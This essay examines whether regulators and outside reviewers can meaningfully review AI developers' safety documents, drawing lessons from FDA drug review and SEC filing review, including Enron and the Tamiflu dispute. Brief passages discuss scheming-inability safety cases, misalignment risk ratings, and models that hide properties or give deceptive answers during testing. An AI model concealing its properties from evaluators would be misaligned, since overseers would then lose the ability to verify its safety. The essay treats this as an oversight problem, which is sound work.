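# Can overseers review the AI safety documents they require?

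## What it means to review a safety document

Companies that build the most capable AI systems write long documents about the harm those systems could do. A typical one describes what a model can do, how the company tested it, what safeguards it has and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Companies write some of these documents voluntarily, but laws in places such as the European Union and California now require others. Much of their value depends on whether someone outside the team that built the model checks their claims.

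On August 14, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a report on the catastrophic risks from its systems. The report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An overseer, who might work for a regulator, a contracted outside reviewer or a legislature, has to decide whether the claims in such a document are true and whether its conclusions follow. Whether overseers can do this depends a good deal on what "review" means, because people use the word both for looking at a table of contents for ten minutes and for spending months examining a company's internal data.

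### The documents and who writes them

The most familiar kind of safety document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, test results and safeguards. The developer's staff write it for the public, which in practice means customers, researchers and journalists. Developers usually publish a new card with each new model.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for such risks, the company issues a report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has publicly deployed and some that it uses only internally. Company specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, then approve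 it and pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four parts. The objective might be that the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people stays below one in ten million. The argument divides that objective into smaller claims, the evidence supports those claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead.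 A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument, and the developer must either answer it or accept it as remaining risk.

The model report is the safety document that signatories of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI send to officials at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

These kinds of document overlap. Anthropic acknowledges that its risk reports share much of their content with its system cards, and Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably already contain the safety argument that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But a reviewer may have to write out a system card's argument before checking it, whereas in a good safety case the developer has already done so.

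### Four depths of review

The shallowest kind of review is an intake check, in which the overseer confirms that a document has arrived and has the required parts. This exposes a late filing or a missing chapter, but a document full of false statements under the right headings would pass. Anthropic's policy includes a similar check, in which a third party assesses about once a year whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

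A read-through means reading the document once from start to end without testing its claims. It can reveal contradictions between chapters and disclosures missing from the summary. Most press coverage of Anthropic's August report led with the company's rating of misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts on goals its makers did not intend), which had gone up from "very low" to "low". The more serious disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, was in Section 4. For eleven months, filters meant to stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon had not run on the contractor chats. Anyone who read as far as Section 4 could find this without special access or technical skill. A read-through will mostly miss confident claims that have no support.

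In an argument review, the reviewer checks whether the stated evidence supports each claim, and whether the claims together imply the conclusion. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, did this for a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. One premise was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph of analogy instead. Somebody reading straight through would probably have accepted the label. An argument reviewer still works from what the developer chose to state, so the argument can look sound even if a test went wrong or the document omits an awkward result.

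The deepest kind of review is re-analysis, in which the reviewer works from the underlying data or the system itself to see whether the stated results hold. It can be partial, and Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers reproduce a selection of the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked at the last two depths on the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's deeper review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered only that section, Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed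 an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Even re-analysis has a blind spot, which may be large in AI. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so a reviewer who reruns the test gets the same clean result as the developer. The argument applies to claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objectives". Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are good enough for showing that a capability is present or for measuring bias. For claims of absence, they want reviewers to look inside the model, and they cite an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Outside reviewers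 do not have access to a model's internals under current rules, and Seth and Sankarapu do not think such methods are mature enough to settle the matter alone.

### How far the hours go

The share of documents that an office can review at a given depth equals the reviewer hours available, divided by the number of documents times the hours each one takes, and capped at one:

share = min(1, H / (D × h))

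Here H is the hours available in a year, D the number of documents and h the hours per document.

Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each have 1,500 hours a year for this work, so H is 15,000. If a read-through takes 10 hours, or three minutes a page for 200 pages, the office can read 1,500 documents a year. If an argument review takes 600 hours, it can do only 25 a year. If 1,500 documents arrive, the office can truthfully announce that it has read them all, but it will have had no time to check any of their arguments. Using all its hours for argument review instead would cover 1.7 percent of the documents. Reviewing the arguments in all 1,500 would take 600 reviewers.

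These numbers are illustrative, but 600 hours is not absurd, since Barrett and colleagues put about four person-months into their review, the equivalent of one person working full-time for four months. The figure could even be low for a risk report, because their safety case covered only one type of risk from one model.

But AI offices are unlikely to receive 1,500 risk reports. Five companies (also invented) that each publish one every three to six months would produce 10 to 20 a year. At 600 hours each, reviewing them would take at most 12,000 hours, so the ten reviewers could check the arguments in all of them and have time left for some system cards. Going by annual totals, it looks like a modest budget could fix the problem.

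Annual totals leave out timing, however. A reviewer with 1,500 hours a year has about 125 a month, so finishing a 600-hour review within a month takes five people doing nothing else. The office of ten can therefore handle two documents at once. If three companies publish in the same month, the office must delay the third review or make it shallower, even though it has enough hours over the year.

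### What a reviewer needs besides hours

Reviewers need time before the decision. A finding that arrives afterwards can change the next decision, or perhaps force a reversal, but it cannot inform the original one. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board. In a full external review, the outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's own. Its August report described its models as of July 15, and METR's two reviews of that report came out on October 20 and November 5.

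A review body will find expertise harder to get than staff time, because it needs people who understand both frontier AI and risk assessment. Buhl and colleagues expect that regulators may have to pay above their usual salaries to hire them. Buhl and colleagues also describe a trade-off between expertise and independence. A company's own safety team knows the models best but has the most reason to be lenient, while an ethics board has less reason to be lenient but also less time and less hands-on knowledge. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers include having no financial interest in the company and knowing how tests can mislead.

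Reviewing a safety document also depends on access to what it omits. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an entry at page 100 that reads "Appendix redacted". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Even a careful argument review of the public version could not have uncovered that addition.

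Giving a reviewer access to evidence does not automatically give everyone else access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore largely have to trust METR, which could work from the data.

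Finally, someone must be able to act on what a review finds. Buhl and colleagues note that a nuclear regulator must approve a plant's safety case before licensing it. METR's position is much weaker. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. Persuasion sometimes works. METR (2026) issued an updated review of a section of the February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. The European Commission has formal powers over the same companies. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists information requests, access to models and recalls, all available from August 2, 2026, a year after the underlying rules took effect.

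### Why look at older regimes

For decades, drug regulators, securities regulators, bank examiners and aviation safety staff have had too little time to review all the pages they receive, and consumers have had privacy notices to read for almost as long as the commercial web has existed. These fields have a record of what reviewers did with the documents and what they missed, which AI has had little time to build. Buhl and colleagues see it as a core lesson from other industries that safety cases need a capable review body, because errors and confirmation bias otherwise get through. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, so the record from older fields is an incomplete guide.

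AI differs from these fields in ways that make review both easier and harder. There are few developers and so fewer documents, which makes close review of each one more realistic than it would be for, say, every listed company. But releases come fast. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that a report whose coverage ended a month earlier would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems rather old. The standards change too. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. By the time a three-month review is finished, the company may have replaced the model and reworded the rule it was reviewed under.

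The test methods are also immature, and more reviewers would not fix that. Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling out one of its capability thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A reviewer could spend 600 hours on such a conclusion and reach a different one, with no test to settle which is right.

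## Drug approval dossiers at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely does re-analysis, the deepest kind of review. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first apply to the agency, and FDA staff rework much of the trial data in the application before they decide. Few other overseers examine the evidence behind a document so closely. Researchers have also tracked what happened to the drugs after approval, which provides some evidence on how well the reviews worked and what happens when reviewers run short of time.

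### One application, from filing to decision

A new-drug application follows the Common Technical Document, a format that regulators in the US, Europe and Japan share. Module 1 holds the forms and the proposed label, which differ from country to country. Module 2 summarises Modules 3 to 5. Module 3 covers how the company makes the drug, Module 4 the laboratory and animal studies, and Module 5 the trials in people.

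Most of the pages are in Module 5, because each trial comes with a clinical study report containing the protocol, the analysis plan, the results and often listings for individual patients. One complete report on the flu drug Tamiflu ran to 8,545 pages, according to *The Story of Influenza Antivirals* in Trust the Evidence, a newsletter by two researchers who spent years obtaining such reports. An application with a dozen trials can exceed 100,000 pages.

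The FDA spends the first 60 days deciding whether the application is complete enough to review. Staff can refuse to file it if a required analysis is missing or the data arrive in an unusable form. The company then gets back three-quarters of its fee and can either fix the problems and resubmit or insist that the agency file the application anyway. Refusal saves reviewers months of work on an application that could not have succeeded.

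If the FDA accepts the application for review, it divides the work by discipline, so no single person has to read the whole dossier. Physicians judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and statisticians examine the trial results. Toxicologists review the animal studies, clinical pharmacologists look at doses and interactions, and chemists check the manufacturing. Inspectors visit factories and some of the trial sites, where they compare the original records with what the company submitted. Since 2025, staff have also had an AI assistant called Elsa. Each discipline writes its own review, a team leader combines the reviews, and a senior official signs the decision.

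Companies must give the FDA patient-level data in a standard electronic format, so its statisticians can check the analysis as well as read the report. If a company reports that its drug cut heart attacks by 20 percent but left out patients who stopped taking it, someone with only the written report might notice the omission, but an FDA statistician can add those patients back, rerun the analysis and see whether the reduction is still 20 percent.

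The FDA aims to decide on 90 percent of applications by a goal date, which is ten months away for a standard application and six for a priority one (roughly, a drug that would significantly improve on existing treatments). For a drug with a new active ingredient, the count now starts at the end of the 60-day filing period, so the goals are twelve and eight months from submission. If the FDA misses the date, the drug is not approved automatically and the company has to keep waiting.

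At the end of its review, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems preventing approval. The company can respond with new analyses or trials, or abandon the application. After an approval, the agency publishes its staff's reviews from each discipline, with trade secrets removed, so outsiders can see where the staff had doubts. Before the agency began publishing complete response letters in bulk in 2025, companies could describe their rejections largely as they chose.

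### Who pays for the reviewers

The application fee for a drug with clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The previous year's fee was $4,682,003, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. By law, application fees supply 20 percent of the user fee programme's revenue (FDA 2026 fee notice, Federal Register). The other 80 percent comes from annual fees on approved products, now $416,857 each. The programme's base revenue for 2027 is about $1.5 billion before adjustments. Industry fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

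A regulator paid by the companies it reviews might go easy on them. The fee's design limits this risk somewhat, because a company owes the fee whether or not its drug succeeds. But the fee law lapses unless Congress renews it every five years, and the current version expires in September 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates its review goals with the industry.

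The fees were meant to speed up reviews from the start. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limits on its reviews, and critics complained mostly about slowness. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the 1992 law that created the fees as a bargain in which the FDA got money for staff, and companies and patient groups got a promise of quicker decisions. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

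Fees have not protected the agency from cuts. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time employees, nearly a fifth of its workforce. The department promised not to cut drug reviewers or inspectors. Even if it kept that promise, the cuts could still affect reviewers, who rely on other staff to schedule meetings, run the computer systems and handle correspondence with companies. The agency soon called some of the dismissed staff back. The effect on the depth of review is hard to see from outside. In *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026), the regulatory consultancy Lachman Consultants wondered whether the staff reductions explained the lower application fee. It also suggested that the fee may have fallen because more companies have been submitting applications that carry one.

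### What happens near a deadline

A deadline tied to funding could make reviewers hurry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by comparing the later safety record of new drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with that of drugs approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious warning a US drug label can carry. Both estimates were very imprecise because such events are rare. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

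The FDA objected immediately. It could not replicate the numbers and sent the journal a detailed letter, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the drug centre, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, drugs approved at other times are a small and possibly unusual comparison group.

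In 2012, Carpenter published another study with different co-authors and a longer run of data. In the first half, they estimated how likely approval was in each month of review for drugs not yet approved, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, this likelihood rose eightfold between the fourth month and the sixth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, the likelihood of approval in the sixth month had been unusually low. When Congress moved the standard deadline from twelve months to ten, the peak for standard drugs moved earlier too.

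The second half covered the safety of 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards. The model allowed for the disease a drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months still had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts.

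Carpenter and colleagues explain this through the agency's incentives. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and missing too many could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff. A poor approval may take years to show up, if it ever does. They suspect, based on data on advisory committees, that the damage happens late in the review, when staff settle the label wording and the plans for managing risks.

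Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and also turn out to be more dangerous. Reviewers approve drugs with clean files early and are still working on the difficult ones when the deadline arrives. If the 2012 results are right, this can't explain the whole gap, because the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have been the most difficult. But it could explain a good part of it.

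The 2012 results may be wrong, though. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear data errors. After they cleaned the data and added variables, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter in an earlier dispute with the same opponents, so each side had a position to defend.

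*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), a later study from outside that dispute, covered 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. After approval, 32 percent of them had a safety event. Products approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), but products reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Speed alone is therefore a poor explanation, and the lower number of events after short reviews is what one would expect if easy cases are approved quickly.

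The best evidence for rushing may come from the calendar, since the time of year does not affect how hard a drug is to assess. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report that 18.64 percent of approvals fell in December, more than double the average for other months, with smaller surges at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges later had more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The December surge was larger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs by the autumn, which suggests that staff were rushing to finish pending work before the year ended.

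Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more novel or complex than others, or that companies timed their submissions to get a lenient December review. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They acknowledge that they could not measure the benefits to patients who got a drug sooner, so the net effect could be beneficial or harmful.

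The evidence that approvals pile up before deadlines is about as strong as any in this area. Some link to later harm seems likely, but I give more weight to the near-doubling in the 2017 study than to the sevenfold odds reported in 2012.

### What the full Tamiflu reports showed

FDA reviewers see the full study reports, but most other people who rely on a drug trial see a journal article. The difference led to a public argument after governments stockpiled Roche's Tamiflu and a similar drug, GlaxoSmithKline's Relenza, in the late 2000s in case of a flu pandemic.

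*Tamiflu, Relenza, and influenza* (Jefferson, Doshi and Heneghan, 2014) traced key assumptions in the US pandemic plan to a six-page article written by Roche. The article pooled ten trials, only two of which have been published in full, and reported that Tamiflu reduced complications and hospital admissions. The World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had both recommended stockpiling the drug without reviewing the underlying trial reports, each thousands of pages long.

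Jefferson and his colleagues were updating a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They decided to ignore the journal articles and work from the reports. Getting the reports took nearly four years. By late 2011 the team had 25,256 pages, of which Roche had released only 3,195. The team eventually collected 107 reports, totalling around 150,000 pages. At three minutes a page, reading them once would take 7,500 hours, or a year of full-time work for five people.

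The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms in adults by less than a day. The treatment trials could not establish whether the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia, because they lacked proper diagnostic definitions. A journal article can include a count of pneumonia cases but omit that doctors had no common definition of pneumonia. The review also found more nausea, vomiting, psychiatric effects and kidney problems among people taking the drug.

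The same group tested how much the extra pages mattered by rating the trials for bias using different documents. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) notes in its timeline of the affair that the more information a document contained, the more biased the trials looked. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments had found something similar across many drugs. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, the institute checked documents for twelve items needed to judge a trial, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items, and journal publications on 46 percent.

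The argument continued. Roche called the Cochrane analysis flawed and published a 69-page response. Some critics fairly pointed out that most of the patients were healthy people with mild flu, so the trials were unlikely to detect an effect on severe illness. Others objected to the choice of analysis. Cochrane counted everyone who had entered a trial with flu-like symptoms, whereas a Roche-funded reanalysis found that only people with laboratory-confirmed flu benefited, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Reviewers with the full data must still judge which group matters more, and a doctor who must prescribe before the test result comes back might reasonably care about everyone with flu-like symptoms.

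Later evidence on hospital admissions has favoured the sceptics. In 2023, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* pooled trials of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) with about 3,400 more patients than earlier analyses, and found no significant reduction in admissions, even in high-risk groups.

Policy hardly changed after the review. The CDC kept recommending the drugs, and England's chief medical officer defended the stockpile. In *Diary of a Tamiflu research parasite*, its notice for a talk by Jefferson, CEBM conceded that the review had not led to "any detectable change in government policy". CEBM is hardly neutral, since Heneghan directed it, but this admission went against its own interest.

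The FDA had reviewed the trial data for Tamiflu, and the label it approved already stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications of flu. The FDA was therefore more cautious than the CDC, which belongs to the same government department and had relied on the article.

### Why the FDA can go this deep

An FDA reviewer who wants a missing table has leverage, because the company cannot sell the drug until the agency is satisfied, and every week without an answer costs it money. The Cochrane team was skilled and patient but had no such power over Roche. It sent the company five requests between June 2010 and February 2011, and the one complete Tamiflu report it held by the end of that year had come from the European regulator. METR also lacked this leverage over Anthropic on its August risk report, because the report covered models the company had already deployed.

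The power to demand data is of little use without people ready to analyse them. Like the FDA, the European Medicines Agency keeps a drug off the market while it reviews an application, and it receives much the same dossier. But its assessors have traditionally relied on the company's analyses and asked for more where they had doubts, rather than analysing the patient-level data themselves. The agency did not begin a pilot to find out whether analysing these data would improve its decisions until September 2022. To do this, it needed statisticians, software and common data formats, which the FDA had spent years building up.

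Fees help pay for the FDA's review capacity. Each year the FDA sets the fees to raise the revenue it needs, so having more products lowers the fee on each one but does not by itself bring in more money. The drawback is that the fees came with a deadline for reviews. A regulator could in principle charge fees without accepting a deadline, but the companies and patients waiting for a drug have good reasons to want one, and people can also die because a review is slow.

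Companies usually name a drug trial's main outcome and method of analysis before the results come in, so an FDA statistician who reruns the analysis can also tell whether the company measured what it promised to. It would be hard to give reviewers of AI safety documents this advantage through legislation. For many of the tests in those documents, developers and reviewers have yet to agree on what a passing result would look like.

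## Company filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission

More than 7,400 companies file regular financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and its staff read only some of those reports. The SEC does not approve companies the way the FDA approves drugs. A business with poor prospects can sell shares to the public as long as it discloses those prospects. Congress set up the system after the stock market crash of 1929, on the principle that companies publish the facts and investors decide for themselves. The SEC warns in *Filing Review Process* (2019) that its reviews do not guarantee that a disclosure is complete or accurate.

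Most AI safety documents have so far been treated much like company filings at the SEC, since a developer can usually release a model without waiting for an official to agree with its system card. The SEC's record is therefore more directly relevant to AI than the FDA's.

### How staff choose filings and question them

Companies send the SEC two main kinds of filing. Periodic filings, such as the annual report (Form 10-K), describe the past year or quarter, and the company doesn't need the SEC to act on them. Transactional filings concern a planned event, such as a merger or a sale of shares. A company going public cannot sell its shares until the SEC declares its registration statement "effective", which gives SEC staff some of the leverage that FDA reviewers have.

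Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review each company's reports at least once every three years. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, which does the reviews, counts in government fiscal years, which start in October, so if it reviewed a company in October 2020, it could wait until September 2024 to review it again.

Staff can also review a company more often than the law requires. Under Section 408, they must consider companies that have corrected past results, those with unusually volatile share prices, the largest by market value, emerging companies with odd price-to-earnings ratios, and companies that matter to a whole sector of the economy. They can also consider any other factor they think relevant. The division keeps its remaining criteria secret, presumably so that companies cannot write their filings to avoid them.

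The choice of companies for extra review depends largely on the judgement of individual offices. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025), only one of the nine industry offices in the Division of Corporation Finance consistently recorded why it had picked a company for an extra review. The guidance on selection had been a draft since 2017 and covered only market value. Division leaders told the auditors that office managers have long experience of judging risk. That may well be true, but an outsider could not tell from the files whether the managers choose well.

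A review can cover the whole filing, the financial statements and related discussion, or a single issue. Reviews of whole annual reports are rare. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the offices for life sciences and for energy and transportation completed none.

When something looks wrong or unclear, staff send the company a comment letter, which may ask for an explanation, a correction or fuller disclosure in future filings. The company answers each comment in writing, and the two sides keep exchanging letters until the staff are satisfied. A company that disagrees can take its case as far as the division's director. The SEC publishes both sides' letters no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends.

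The SEC's routine review of a company's filing is roughly an argument review of part of a document. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) reports that one SEC employee called it a "desk audit" because the reviewer uses only what is available from a desk. Reviewers check that a company has explained how it calculates its revenue, but they do not examine its books to see whether it followed that method. If a company lies about how much it earned, a routine review will probably miss it.

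### How much the staff get through

The review programme had just under 300 staff in 2025, most of them accountants or lawyers. Over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, staff completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports. That is about 3,350 a year, or 45 percent of companies, while the three-year rule requires only about 2,500. Over the same two years, staff also screened 9,531 transactional filings and reviewed 3,352 of them.

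If each of the 300 has 1,500 hours a year for this work, the average review can take at most 90 hours. The real figure must be lower, because some of the 300 are managers or support staff and screening also takes time. Barrett and colleagues' review of a single safety case took several times as long.

Most reviews seem to end without a letter. Jenkins (2026), in *Corp Fin Comment Trends*, cites the data company Audit Analytics, which found 1,074 comment-letter exchanges about periodic filings in 2023 and 975 in 2024, or about three for every ten annual report reviews. There were 1,485 in 2016. Audit Analytics reported that when accountants asked about an earlier decline, SEC staff said they were concentrating on the most important topics. Fewer letters could also mean that companies' disclosures have improved or that reviewers are looking less hard, and the counts alone are not enough to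 tell which explanation is right.

The division has fewer people than it did during those two years. It had 429 staff at the end of fiscal 2024 and lost 14 percent of them over the next year, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The SEC counted 377 by December 2025. Fees on securities trades cover the agency's budget, but Congress decides how much it may spend, so a rush of new filings does not automatically bring money for more reviewers. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), the SEC requested about $185 million for the division, which writes rules and advises companies as well as reviewing filings.

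The Inspector General found that the programme generally completes more annual report reviews in years when it has more staff. This finding doesn't show how good the reviews are. Katherine Gunny and Judith Hermis reported in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (2020) that review quality falls when staff are busy. This is hard to establish, because a reviewer who raises few points may have been rushed or may have had a filing with few problems.

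There is less doubt that urgent filings push out routine ones. The SEC used to review every initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and spent whatever time was left on annual reports. It examined 805 IPO filings in 1995 and 1,350 in 2000. In fiscal 2001, staff gave a full or financial review to only 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, about 16 percent. About 53 percent of companies had gone three years without one. Coverage is much better now, partly because there are fewer than half as many companies.

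### Enron's unread annual reports

Enron, a Texas pipeline company that had become an energy trader, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history on December 2, 2001. SEC staff had not reviewed Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000.

SEC staff had reviewed four earlier Enron annual reports, for 1991, 1995, 1996 and 1997, the last three only because Enron or its affiliates had a transaction pending. The review of the 1996 report took three days and produced no comments. For 1997, staff looked at the financial statements and sent 15 comments in September 1998. Enron had not answered by January 12, 1999, when it filed to sell new securities. Staff told Enron the sale could not go ahead until it dealt with the comments, and Enron replied on January 14. Even with hindsight, the Senate investigators thought the comments had little to do with the later fraud.

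The SEC finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999. It already aimed to review each company every three years, though it often failed to, and on that schedule Enron was not due for another review until 2002. Staff flagged the 2001 annual report after critical press coverage, but Enron never filed that report, which was due on April 1, 2002. The three-year rule in section 408 would therefore not have forced anyone to read the reports that mattered.

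Better selection might have led SEC staff to review Enron's 2000 report. Securities law experts told the Senate investigators that Enron's extremely fast growth and its move from energy into trading should have attracted attention. The report also listed more than 50 pages of affiliates. But the SEC confirmed that its other screening criteria would not have selected the report either. Enron had also filed several registration statements for new securities in its last few years, and staff screened them all but chose none for a full or financial review.

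Footnote 16 of Enron's 2000 report described the company's dealings with related parties, including partnerships run by one of its own senior officers. A version of the note had appeared a year earlier. The Senate investigators thought the note would probably have led staff to ask questions if they had reviewed the report, and that those questions might have exposed at least some of the wrongdoing. The evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion, because the reviewer would have been working from a desk and Enron would have written the answers.

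The SEC also missed a chance to check Enron's accounting outside its reviews of annual reports. In 1992 its staff allowed an Enron subsidiary to use mark-to-market accounting, which let it book the estimated future profit on a contract immediately. The SEC had no procedure for checking later whether the company was using the method properly.

### The case for private readers

The SEC has never claimed to catch every false statement. Its defenders would say it does not have to, because many other people have reasons to read a company's filings, including more experts in that company's business than the SEC could hire.

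Auditors can examine a company's records, so they can do some of the re-analysis that SEC staff cannot, although in a large company they check only a sample of transactions. Analysts and fund managers read filings to decide what to buy. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a particularly strong motive to find what a company would rather hide.

The law punishes false statements after a company files them. If a registration statement misleads investors about something important, they can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors, auditors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), who can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care. For annual reports, investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness, but the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each report and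 can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. People at the company therefore have good reason to check these documents carefully, even if the SEC never reviews them.

Enron provides some support for this view. At least one large institutional investor kept the company out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998 because its filings were so complicated. The short seller James Chanos told a House committee in 2002 that his firm began studying Enron's 1999 annual report, one of the three reports that SEC staff never reviewed, in October 2000 and bet against the shares the following month. His firm read the notes on related-party deals repeatedly and could not work out what they meant for Enron's finances, but that was enough to make a short seller suspicious.

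Most other private readers failed. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, certified the accounts. All 15 analysts who covered Enron at major Wall Street firms recommended the shares when news of the misconduct broke, and ten still did three weeks later. Credit rating agencies rated Enron's debt a safe investment until four days before the bankruptcy. Many of these people had a financial reason not to challenge the company. The analysts' employers wanted Enron's banking business, and Enron paid its directors about $350,000 each in 2000, more than twice the national average. The rating agencies had fewer conflicts of interest and mainly failed to ask hard enough questions.

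Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion through lawsuits, much of it from banks. The money came years after the collapse and covered only part of their losses.

### How closely investors read

Enron may have been an exception, and Congress tightened the rules for auditors and analysts afterwards. Research on thousands of ordinary filings gives a better idea of whether investors normally read them.

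Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They used a statistical method to sort the text into 150 topics, and three of these account for virtually all of the growth: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. The reports also became more repetitive and less specific.

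New accounting and SEC requirements explain most of the added length. Liability probably adds to it, since having warned investors about a danger helps a company if they sue, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep old warnings and add new ones. The legal risk that is supposed to make up for officials not reading the reports may therefore also make them harder for anyone else to read. The SEC's current leaders want to cut requirements that they think burden companies without helping investors, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*.

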